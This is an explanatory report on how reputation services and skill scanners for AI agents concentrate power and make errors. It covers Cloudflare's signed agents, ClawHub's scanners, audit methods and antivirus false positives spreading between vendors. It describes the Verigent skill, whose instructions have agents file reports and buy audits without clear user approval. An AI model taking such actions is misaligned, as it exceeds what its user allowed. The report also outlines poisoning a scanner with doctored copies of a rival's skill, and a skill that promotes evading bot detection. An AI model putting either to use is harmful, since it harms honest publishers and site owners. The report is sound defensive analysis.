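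The Herfindahl index combines the resulting shares into one number by adding up the squares of the percentages. It reaches 10,000 when a single service has a 100 percent share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized services that would produce the same index.

Three imaginary services, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have 20 agent developers between them. Alder serves four, Birch ten and Cedar six, but Alder's four include the largest, so Alder answers 60% of all lookups, Birch 25% and Cedar 15%. An investigator then discovers that Birch resells Alder's data.

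| Method of counting | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By developers | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3,800 | 2.6 |
| By lookups | 60% | 25% | 15% | 4,450 | 2.2 |
| By lookups, traced to the source of the data | 85% | – | 15% | 7,450 | 1.3 |

The calculation for lookups is 60² + 25² + 15² = 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. Counting Birch's share as Alder's gives 85² + 15² = 7,225 + 225 = 7,450. Birch has no verdicts of its own, but a regulator who looked only at the first row would think it was the most important company in the market.

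Real services seldom just resell the data they buy, so the investigator has to find out how they use it. If Birch takes its verdicts on web addresses from Alder but judges files itself, and each kind of check makes up half its lookups, then only half of Birch's share belongs to Alder. The shares become 72.5, 12.5 and 15%, and the index is about 5,640. But if Birch blocks everything Alder blocks and adds items of its own, Alder can still cut a shop off from all of Birch's customers, so the full 7,450 is the right figure for judging Alder's power to block.

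The index also assumes that each lookup goes to one service. Some relying parties query several and block an item if any of them flags it, so each of those services can block it alone. It is then simpler to drop the index and report, for each service, the percentage of agent activity it could stop by itself. These percentages can add up to more than 100.

Tracing the data is the hardest step, since a company may prefer not to say whose verdicts it sells. Documentation and contracts help where they are available. Timing can also reveal that one service depends on another. If Birch repeatedly lists and delists the same harmless shops a few minutes after Alder does, it is probably copying Alder.

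### What the published market shares measure

Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, report that Cloudflare is used by roughly 20% of all websites and by over 80% of those with a reverse proxy, a server that receives a site's visitors on its behalf. Both figures can be right, because most sites have no reverse proxy. But Hogg and Hwang also state that "more than 82 percent of the web" uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which can't be right if only a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare at all. Earlier in the article, they give 82% as Cloudflare's share of the market for software that protects websites against bots and floods of traffic.

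The mistake matters a great deal to anyone judging Cloudflare as a chokepoint. If all of Cloudflare's customers blocked an agent, it would lose access to about one website in five, which is a serious loss but leaves most websites open to it. The share of visits it lost might be higher or lower than a fifth, depending on how much its users favour the sites that Cloudflare protects. A travel agent's software, for example, could be severely limited if most airlines were Cloudflare customers and barely affected if none were.

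Google Safe Browsing's reach among browsers can be measured by the combined share of those that check it. Chrome, Safari and Firefox all do, so the list covers a large majority of human browsing. That share doesn't measure its reach among agents, because many fetch pages without a browser, and a developer who builds an agent on a browser's engine doesn't have to switch the check on. Browser surveys also try to exclude bots. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic, The Decoder reported. But most kinds of bot are not agents, so that figure doesn't measure agents' activity either.

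Certificates are the easiest to count, since public logs record them and anyone can sort the entries by issuer. But the count overstates the market share of authorities whose certificates expire sooner. An authority whose certificates last 45 days has to issue four in the time that another issues one lasting 180 days. If each served the same number of websites, the first would appear to have 80% of the market. Counting websites by the issuer of their current certificate avoids the problem.

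None of these figures measures agents' lookups, and the operator of a reputation service may not be able to count them all. Google, for instance, can count the Safe Browsing lookups that reach its servers but not those answered from a downloaded list. To count the rest, a regulator would have to ask the agents' developers, who could log each lookup, the service consulted and the action that followed. With such logs from the ten or twenty largest developers, a regulator could work out most of the shares that the Herfindahl index requires.

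### The dispute over signed agents

Cloudflare's power over agents became controversial in August 2025, when the company introduced a category called signed agents. Lee, in *The age of agents*, sets out three conditions for the category: an end user generally directs the agent, its requests carry a Web Bot Auth signature that Cloudflare can validate, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. Developers apply through a form on Cloudflare's website. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare promised its large customers a way to set one rule for all signed agents.

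Jordi Montes, a programmer who writes as Positive Blue, objected that Cloudflare had put itself in charge of admission to the open web. "We need protocols, not gatekeepers," he wrote in a post quoted in Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* Montes agrees that websites need a way to identify agents, but he would have agents carry portable proof of who authorised them and for what, which any website could verify without consulting Cloudflare. Ingram points out that Montes has developed a payment service for agents and so has an interest in their spread, but still finds the argument worth considering. Ingram thinks well of Cloudflare's motives but hesitates to give more power to a company that already runs so much of the internet's infrastructure.

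Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approves of the signatures but objects, on more practical grounds, to the curated list. By his account, an agent needs a minimum volume of traffic to be listed and is dropped if it becomes inactive. He accepts that this keeps the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers. But a newcomer may be unable to attract enough traffic to qualify without already being on the list. An agent for a small profession, such as one that helps piano tuners order parts, might never qualify however well it behaved.

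A month before the launch, Hogg and Hwang had made a related case about Cloudflare's one-click blocking of AI crawlers. Under robots.txt, each website sets its own rules, and no single organisation can shut a crawler out everywhere. They argued that Cloudflare had replaced that arrangement with a block list it updates "periodically and unilaterally". They would rather extend robots.txt so that a site could, for instance, accept AI search but refuse AI training.

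Cloudflare says that site owners decide. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) did not mention the critics but addressed their main point by proposing an open format in which "anyone can maintain and host" a list of agents. A website could combine lists from several publishers or ignore Cloudflare's. The separate controls for search bots, agents and training bots also give site owners more say than the verified list alone did.

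These changes answer part of the complaint. Cloudflare can't force a website to admit or refuse anyone, and a site that dislikes its judgement can substitute another. But separate rules for each category make it more important who assigns the categories, and Cloudflare does. Developers state a bot's purpose when they apply, but Cloudflare reserves the right to recategorize the bot if its documentation or behaviour suggests a different purpose. If Cloudflare reclassified an agent as a training bot, the agent would lose access to every site that blocks training, even though none of those sites had made a decision about it.

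The disagreement is largely about how site owners use their freedom, and neither side offers figures. If most owners keep the defaults and few import anyone else's list, the critics are right in practice even though Cloudflare is right about the settings. Researchers could help settle this by sending two copies of the same agent on the same harmless errand to 1,000 websites behind Cloudflare. One copy would sign its requests with a key on Cloudflare's list and the other with an unlisted key. Suppose 900 sites admitted the listed copy. If 870 of those also admitted the unlisted one, a developer could operate without Cloudflare's approval. If only 300 did, approval would be close to a licence to operate on those sites. Repeating the errand at sites that don't use Cloudflare would show whether the list had influence beyond the company's customers.

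### One reputation service judging another

Some reputation services reach agents as skills, so they depend on the registries that distribute skills. One of them, Verigent, has an agent check the other party's reputation before a transaction and tells it whether to proceed. ClawHub scanned the skill in May 2026 and labeled it Review. In *Verigent* (2026), ClawHub advises users to decide first "whether you trust Verigent as an external reputation authority".

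The skill's instructions require the agent to follow Verigent's recommendation. They also describe how to file reports that permanently lower another party's standing and how to buy a $5 audit, without clearly requiring the user's approval for either. The reports can disclose details of the user's transactions to Verigent. ClawHub therefore recommended treating the score as advisory when the stakes are high and asking the user before any report or payment.

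Anyone can check these points against the skill's own text, and ClawHub did not block the skill, so there is little reason to suspect it of hampering a competitor. But ClawHub was still judging a competitor, since Verigent sells audits of skills and ClawHub performs its own. An investigator tracing dependence should record this kind of link as well as shared data. Even if Verigent gathered every verdict independently, it could lose many of its users if ClawHub changed one label. ClawHub's sensible advice to think before trusting an outside authority also applies to ClawHub.

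## Testing how often the verdicts are wrong

A reader can check a single label by hand, such as the one on Verigent, but not a whole catalogue, so finding out how often the labels are wrong means testing a sample.

A scanner can flag a harmless skill or pass a harmful one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful skills it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless skills it passes. People who act on the flags also need to know its precision, which is the share of flagged skills that are harmful. A scanner that flagged every skill would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, so a customer can learn very little from any one of these rates alone.

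### How ClawHub reached its verdicts

*ClawHub Security Signals*, written by staff of OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describes how the registry worked on 31 May 2026, when it held 67,453 skills with a complete verdict. Three scanners examined the skills:

| Scanner | What it inspects | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
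| VirusTotal | Bundled files, for known malware and bad addresses | 7.8% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analyser | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities, for excessive or undisclosed power | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

In a step ClawHub calls ClawScan, an AI model then read the scanners' findings and the skill's origin, metadata and any moderation history, and labelled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts. ClawScan labelled 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

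The scanners only advised the model. Of the 206 malicious skills, 50 had no flag from any scanner, and SkillSpector had flagged about a third of the skills that ClawScan called clean. A consistent mistake by GPT-5.5 could therefore affect almost the entire catalogue, however many scanners ClawHub consulted. *Signals* warns that a different model could move the boundary between clean and suspicious.

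ClawHub has since dropped VirusTotal from its published checks and now uses A.I.G, Tencent's scanner. According to OpenClaw, A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan but can't block a skill by itself. The error rates measured in the spring apply to the earlier setup.

### Scanners that flag different skills

Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue, were flagged by all three scanners. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

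These figures are less bad than they sound, because SkillSpector flagged nearly half the catalogue and the others less than a tenth each, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have had a match. It raised 26,527 of the 29,153 flags that no other scanner matched. If the three scanners had flagged skills at random, at the same rates, all three would have flagged the same skill in about 170 cases. The actual overlap is nearly three times as large, though still small.

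Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners inspect different things. Antivirus engines search files for harmful code, while SkillSpector checks how much power a skill's instructions give the agent, so they seldom flag the same skills.

Flag rates differ about as much between marketplaces as between scanners. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills at ClawHub, 23% at skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. To test whether ClawHub's skills were worse, the researchers ran one scanner, made by Cisco, on skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. It flagged 16.7% and 14.0% respectively, so the choice of scanner probably explains most of the gap between those two marketplaces' own rates.

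In a comparison of five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The disagreement doesn't show which scanner was right, and even close agreement would prove little if one scanner had copied another.

### Comparing the scanners with human reviewers

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the verdicts of ClawHub's scanners with those of two people with seven and five years of relevant experience. Xiong and Zhang began with the 61,990 skills in a June snapshot that had a clear verdict from all three scanners. They kept only those whose current files exactly matched a March archive, so that the scanners and the two people would judge the same files. That left 276 skills, from which they drew 180. At least one scanner had flagged 80 of these, and none had flagged the other 100.

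The reviewers worked separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed the cases they disagreed on. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved a person's attention, whether about privacy, money or something else. A skill's ability to do something sensitive was not enough. They flagged 69 of the 180 skills.

Because the sample contained some groups of skills in higher proportion than others, Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

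| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scanner | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) |
| Static analyser | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) |

The AI scanner found far more problems than the others but also flagged nearly one in five of the skills the reviewers thought acceptable. The static analyser passed most acceptable skills but missed almost four in five problems. About half of VirusTotal's flags were wrong by the reviewers' standard, which covers more than the malware VirusTotal mainly looks for.

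The most worrying result is that the reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The published rates imply that about 39% of the whole pool deserved a flag, so clean results from all three scanners lowered the chance of a problem only from about 39% to 24%.

The 276 skills are not a fair sample of ClawHub. The pool included only skills whose latest version dated from March or earlier, and more recently updated skills may differ. The study is good evidence that the scanners make many mistakes of both kinds, but its percentages can't be used as error rates for the registry.

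### False alarms and their causes

A test on skills whose labels are already known avoids the need for new reviewers. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, reported results for 80 malicious and 60 benign skills that they had set aside while tuning the scanners on 560 others:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills wrongly flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
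| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, a tool that matches files against malware rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco's scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with an AI model | 68 | 40 |
| The researchers' own system | 68 | 5 |

The system has an AI agent try the skill on a sealed-off computer, carrying out the safe steps and only recording the dangerous ones. Other models then assess this record alongside the skill's text and the results of ordinary scanning. Observing the skill in use made the largest difference. With only the text, the system wrongly flagged 21 benign skills and missed 26 malicious ones. Adding the record reduced these errors to 5 and 17.

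The comparison favours the new system because its main model was about fifteen times the size of the one the researchers gave Cisco's scanner. The labels also vary in reliability. The 60 benign skills came from a collection of 300, 200 of which were from a public list of recommended skills that the researchers had not checked for security, so a few of the "false alarms" could be real problems.

The error rates measured for Cisco's scanner depend heavily on which alerts count as flagging a skill. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert from the version without an AI model, which caught 91% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 55% of benign ones. Yang and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated high or critical. On their 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, it caught 36% and wrongly flagged 12%. The two tests used different skills, so the threshold may not explain the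 whole difference, but a customer who saw only one test would get a misleading idea of the product.

Yang and colleagues also examined why the detectors they tested had flagged harmless skills. In 36% of the findings they reviewed, the reason was access to passwords, settings or other local data. One detector blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, because the skill sent a key to the ClawCall service, which had issued the key for that purpose.

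Such access is too common to be much of a warning. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network, and found at least one in 85%. K-Dense, a company that publishes 163 skills for scientists, had the same trouble with the scanner it uses. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the scanner's 34 critical findings came from three rules that flag a skill if it both reads a stored setting and contacts the network, which any skill that logs in to an online service with a key may do. K-Dense is judging its own products, but it publishes the scan results, and its explanation agrees with what Yang and colleagues found.

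Some of these errors are easy to fix. Yang and colleagues added instructions to one AI-based detector that in effect told it to consider the purpose of a suspicious operation. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on a new set of 150 benign skills fell from 66 to 9, and the detector also missed fewer malicious skills. The gains were smaller with other models, and the overall result got worse in one of the nine combinations of model and test set.

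Scanners can also misjudge a skill when they read it without the project it belongs to. Holzbauer and colleagues selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analyser had rated as serious risks, excluding those from ClawHub, which have no linked GitHub project. They sampled 3,000 of these skills and could download the projects for 2,887. An AI model then compared each skill with its project's description and code, at a cost of about one cent per skill. Only 15 skills, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

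These results don't establish that 99.5% of scanner flags are false. The model read at most 100 lines from each of three project files, and a careful attacker can place a malicious skill in a project that looks respectable. Two researchers checked a random sample of 20 flagged projects and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. But if 15% of the cases had been harmful, a sample of 18 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none. The human check therefore supports the view that most of these flags were false alarms, but it can't confirm a harmful share as low as 0.52%. That figure also doesn't apply directly to the 46.8% of skills flagged at ClawHub, because those flags came from other scanners and another catalogue.

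### "Needs review" and "malicious" are different verdicts

About two thirds of the AI scanner's flags were justified by Xiong and Zhang's standard, but hardly any of the flags that Holzbauer and colleagues examined were justified by theirs. Both results can be right because the researchers were looking for different things. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers could count a flag as correct if the skill deserved a person's attention, for example because it stored its user's password carelessly. Holzbauer and colleagues were looking for projects that seemed malicious, so a flag on an honest but careless project would count as a false alarm.

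ClawHub's own labels mix several kinds of concern. *Signals* describes a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 because it uses the person's existing login, but ClawScan rated it clean because it does so openly and for its stated purpose. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a remote control for Roku TV devices, which ClawScan labelled suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram and this wasn't clearly disclosed. A browsing skill that promoted ways around websites' bot detection was labelled malicious. It might not harm its user, so ClawHub was in effect enforcing a rule about acceptable tools.

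These distinctions matter to a developer deciding which labels should stop an agent. OpenClaw's install command refuses skills labelled malicious, so it would have blocked 206 skills under the labels of 31 May. Also refusing those labelled suspicious would have blocked another 25,504, more than a third of the catalogue, and neither VirusTotal nor the static analyser had flagged 77% of those. Following SkillSpector's recommendations directly would be stricter still. In a later collection of ClawHub's audit reports, Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of skills.

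### When harmful skills are rare

Even a fairly good scanner produces mostly false alarms if few of the items it checks are harmful. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are harmful. A scanner with 61% sensitivity catches 61 of them. With 81.3% specificity, it also flags 18.7% of the 9,900 harmless skills, or about 1,850. Only 61 of its roughly 1,910 flags, about 3%, are correct.

The sensitivity and specificity are borrowed from Xiong and Zhang's AI scanner for illustration. Their reviewers were looking for skills that needed attention, and the same scanner might do better or worse at finding malicious ones. The arithmetic shows how precision depends on the share of harmful skills, known as the base rate:

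| Harmful skills in 10,000 | Caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 1,851 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 610 | 1,683 | 27% |
| 3,900 | 2,379 | 1,141 | 68% |

Xiong and Zhang measured a precision of 67% for the scanner because their pool had about the same base rate as the last row. At the first row's base rate, the same scanner's precision would be only 3%.

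A clean result may also reduce the risk less than a user expects. In the first row, the scanner passes about 8,090 skills, including 39 harmful ones, so the chance that a passed skill is harmful is about 0.5%, down from 1% before scanning.

For half of the flags in the first row to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only 61 of the 9,900 harmless skills, which would require a specificity of 99.4%. An operator could instead use the scanner to choose which skills to inspect by hand. Checking 1,910 skills is a lot of work, but much less than checking 10,000, and the 1,850 innocent publishers would not have to appeal against a block.

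The true share of skills that are malicious is uncertain and can change quickly. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. *Signals* cites an audit by the security company Koi Research that found 341 among 2,857 skills at ClawHub, or 12%, after attackers had flooded the registry. The same scanner would have had much lower precision in the first catalogue than in the second.

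### How to test a service

Vendors' own scores are a poor substitute for an independent test. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 test cases, and reports that A.I.G scored above 0.98 out of 1 on it with the strongest AI models. The score combines sensitivity and precision. When Yang and colleagues ran A.I.G with an open model, it averaged about 0.87 on a sample of the benchmark and 0.73 on skills from public registries. The weaker model probably explains some of the drop, but skills made for a test also tend to be easier to classify than those that attackers and ordinary authors publish.

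An independent test should start with a random sample of the items the service has judged, including many that it passed. At least two people should label each item without seeing the verdict, recording whether they think it is malicious, merely risky, harmless or impossible to judge. Labels taken from earlier work should be rechecked the same way. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that the survey had confirmed as malicious and judged only 95 of them malicious. They classed 34 as benign and the rest as risky or unclear.

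The sample size depends on how rare the harm is. If reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 300 skills that the service passed, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all passed skills are harmful. At 20 minutes a skill, two people reviewing all 300 would each need 100 hours, which a regulator or a large customer could manage. To estimate sensitivity, the auditor will usually have to add known malicious skills, because a random sample may contain hardly any malicious ones.

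The auditor should report separate error rates for each type of item. Suppose a test includes 900 malicious programs and 100 skills that do harm only through their written instructions. A service that catches 95% of the programs and 20% of the skills has an overall sensitivity of 87.5%, but a developer who mainly needs to check skills couldn't tell from that figure that the service misses most of the harmful ones. The auditor should also report a separate rate for popular skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills had 47% of all downloads, so a mistake about one of those affects far more agents than a mistake about a rarely used skill.

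An audit should keep "unknown" separate from "clean". *Signals* had no current VirusTotal answer for 1,813 skills and counted them as unflagged when it measured overlap. Xiong and Zhang instead excluded the 3,185 skills that lacked a clear answer from at least one scanner. If a service flags 60 of 100 harmful skills, passes 20 and gives no answer on 20, its sensitivity is 60% when the unknowns count as unflagged and 75% when they are excluded. An auditor should publish both figures. Some detectors treat a file they can't read as evidence of malice, which caused 6% of the false-alarm findings that Yang and colleagues reviewed. ClawHub's current labels, Pending and Error, let a developer avoid treating an unknown result as either clean or malicious.

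A scanner that uses an AI model can give different answers for the same item, so each item should be tested several times to measure how often the verdict changes. Yang and colleagues ran A.I.G three times on the same skills with the same settings. Depending on the test set, between 11% and 64% of the skills got different verdicts, even though the overall scores were mostly stable. A skill close to the boundary could therefore be blocked or admitted by chance.

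Results also go out of date. ClawHub's catalogue grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 over 91 days in spring 2026, and the operator later changed the scanners. K-Dense rescans its whole collection whenever its scanner or AI model changes, and at least every 30 days. An auditor could reasonably retest at the same points. Outsiders can run ClawHub's scanners and AI judge themselves with the ClawScan tool, which is available with instructions on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in the Go language.

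Auditors will also need their own copies of the skills. A public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible during Xiong and Zhang's study, and they could continue only because they had saved a copy in March. At each retest, auditors should keep some of the old skills for comparison and add newly published ones. Part of the sample should remain secret, or the operator could tune the scanner to pass the test.

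## Tracing how one wrong verdict reaches many agents

An error rate counts each wrong verdict once, whether one agent acts on it or a million do. A wrong verdict can reach many agents because many relying parties read the same list, other services copy it, or other services make the same mistake independently. The owner of a wrongly blocked site needs to know which of these happened, because a shared list needs only one correction, while each copy or independent mistake may need its own.

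### One entry that flagged the whole web

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google warned users that almost every site in its search results "may harm your computer". Google normally shows this warning only for sites on its list of sites that install malicious software. That morning's update to the list included the entry "/", which matches every web address. Softpedia's *Any link returned by search results has been flagged as being harmful* quotes Marissa Mayer, a Google vice president, who attributed the mistake to "human error".

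Google had released the update in stages, so by its account the warnings began between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time and stopped between 7:10 and 7:25, after on-call engineers restored the old file. Each user had the problem for about 40 minutes. Clicking a result led to an error message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009). People could still type an address they knew, but an agent that found its pages through search and treated the warning as binding would have been unable to reach any.

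The mistake also overwhelmed StopBadware, a non-profit that helped Google set the criteria for the list. Millions of users went to its website for an explanation and knocked it offline. Mayer first suggested that StopBadware had caused the problem, but later accepted that Google had.

A simple test before release, checking that the update didn't block any of a few thousand well-known sites, would have caught this entry. Google later promised "more robust file checks". A longer pause after the first stage might also have limited the damage, but it would have delayed every correct entry too, and many phishing sites disappear within minutes. Under the matching procedure Google now documents, a bare "/" would match nothing, because every combination the client checks begins with a host name.

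Google found the 2009 error quickly partly because it was so broad. A mistaken entry for one ink shop would not alert Google, and agents would follow it just as consistently.

### When services copy one another

Antivirus companies can see one another's verdicts on VirusTotal, which also passes samples to companies whose scanners may have missed something. In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether companies were copying the verdicts they saw there. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and then uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

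*On the way to better testing*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company repeated the test with more files. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, other companies had flagged all ten files that Kaspersky had flagged, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file. Kaspersky conceded that some of these companies might have flagged the files because of their own over-sensitive rules. The ten files Kaspersky had not flagged could have shown how often that happened, but it published no detection count for them.

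A rival, ESET, had flagged none of the files but criticised the demonstration in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). It pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one product had called them merely "suspicious". It added that some companies might have flagged a file only until an analyst could look at it. But ESET agreed that a company that adds a detection without checking the file can spread a false positive through the whole industry "in a very short time". The two companies later published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, which said VirusTotal was not to blame.

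Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a test without flagging any files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent two slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. He said seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later. Sharov was recalling an experiment from at least three years earlier, but if he remembered it correctly, a few over-sensitive scanners were enough to start the spread without a respected company's involvement.

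Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files couldn't check them all by hand, so they treated a file as malicious if enough scanners flagged it. A company that correctly passed a harmless file that others had flagged then lost marks for missing a threat. The same could happen to reputation services for agents if auditors graded them against other services' verdicts.

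### How antivirus engines influence one another

For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files daily for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 antivirus engines. Sixteen engines fell into five groups whose members gave nearly identical verdicts at nearly identical times. In the largest group, of six engines, any two matched almost perfectly on about 98% of the files.

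Some of this similarity comes from business arrangements. *MalDICT* (2023) identifies 11 products that use Bitdefender's engine to varying degrees. A single mistake at Bitdefender could therefore satisfy a rule that blocks a file only when five engines flag it, though the developer using that rule may think it is cautious. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels, deals with this by counting related products as one vote.

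To look for influence, Zhu and colleagues counted how often one engine changed its verdict on a file within a week after another had made the same change. Several engines, including those of F-Secure and Comodo, often followed others. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because two companies may react separately to the same news, and an engine that changes its verdicts often will follow others by chance.

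Engines that changed a file's verdict from malicious to harmless tended to do so soon after another engine had made the same change. Engines that had called the file harmless all along had less effect. The owner of a wrongly flagged file should therefore start with the service most likely to have been the source of the error, then show the others that it has withdrawn its verdict.

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, doubt that copying and licensing explain most of the agreement. They analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 and found that such direct links could account for about 60% of the agreement between engines. They counted correct verdicts as well as errors, which helps explain the rest, since two good engines will agree about a lot of real malware without any connection.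 The share that direct links could explain grew over the decade, possibly because companies were exchanging more data.

### A slow copy can do more damage than the original

Suppose a harmless weather data service gets 200,000 requests a day from agents, all of which first check it with a reputation service and obey the verdict. Alder, the imaginary reputation service that handles 60% of lookups, mistakenly lists the weather service as malicious. Birch, which handles 25%, copies the entry at once. Alder removes the entry after three days, but Birch keeps its copy for another seven days.

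| Period | Services blocking | Requests lost per day | Requests lost in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | Alder and Birch | 170,000 | 510,000 |
| Days 4 to 10 | Birch | 50,000 | 350,000 |

The weather service loses 360,000 requests to Alder's block (200,000 × 0.6 × 3) and 500,000 to Birch's (200,000 × 0.25 × 10). The copy does more damage than the original although Birch has less than half of Alder's share. This happens whenever Birch removes the entry more than 4.2 days after Alder does. If Birch had removed it at the same time as Alder, the service would have lost only 150,000 requests to Birch's block.

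The owner may not realise that the problem has continued. On the fourth day, traffic jumps from 30,000 requests to 150,000, and Alder confirms that the listing is gone. The owner could easily assume that the quarter of traffic still missing is from customers who haven't come back yet.

Alder could reduce the damage by publishing its removals as prominently as its listings and notifying the services that license its data. It can't do much about a service that copies without permission. Birch could solve the problem by recording where each entry came from and deleting the entry when the source does, unless Birch has its own evidence.

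### Allegations of deliberate poisoning

Anyone who understands how verdicts spread could start a false one on purpose. In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had secretly done this to competitors for more than ten years. In the story, which iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said engineers had put malicious code into copies of common software and sent the copies anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' products would flag a doctored copy and then the original, because the two looked similar.

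Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, called the accusations "complete nonsense" in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). He wrote that his company had itself been a victim in November 2012, when its products flagged genuine files from the gaming platform Steam and two other companies. Sharov, whose company competes with Kaspersky, also doubted the claim of sabotage.

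The attacks were real, whoever was responsible. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, recalled that in March 2013 the company's antivirus product had quarantined harmless printer software. He needed about six hours to discover that someone had added malicious code to a similar file, and over the following months his team found thousands of files doctored the same way. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer case.

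The method would suit an attack on skills. An attacker could insert a password-stealing line into several copies of a competitor's skill and submit them to a scanner. If the scanner looks for similar text, it may flag the original when its author next publishes an update. The attacker needs no access to the reputation service and doesn't have to accuse anyone.

### When a better tool leaves its users worse off

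Relying parties often choose the same service because it is the most accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can leave all of them worse off, even without any unusual failure. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

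The result needs two conditions. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is worth more on average than the second choice in the same ranking. The firm that hires second then does better by using a new, independent ranking than by hiring the runner-up from its rival's. The other is that the firm hiring second benefits if its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If both hold, then however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither adopted it.

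Suppose two agents each have to book one of three translators, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to the agents' users. Each agent's own ranking puts the best translator first 57% of the time, and a shared reputation service does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order, an agent can expect the following value:

| The agent's choice | If the other agent uses its own ranking | If the other agent uses the shared service |
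|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The shared service | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The shared service is the better choice in both columns, so both agents use it and get 61.8. They would have got 62.1 if both had relied on their own rankings.

The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it depends on the shared service being only slightly better than the agents' own rankings. If the service put the best translator first 61% of the time, both agents would gain from sharing it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%. Their conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but in Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

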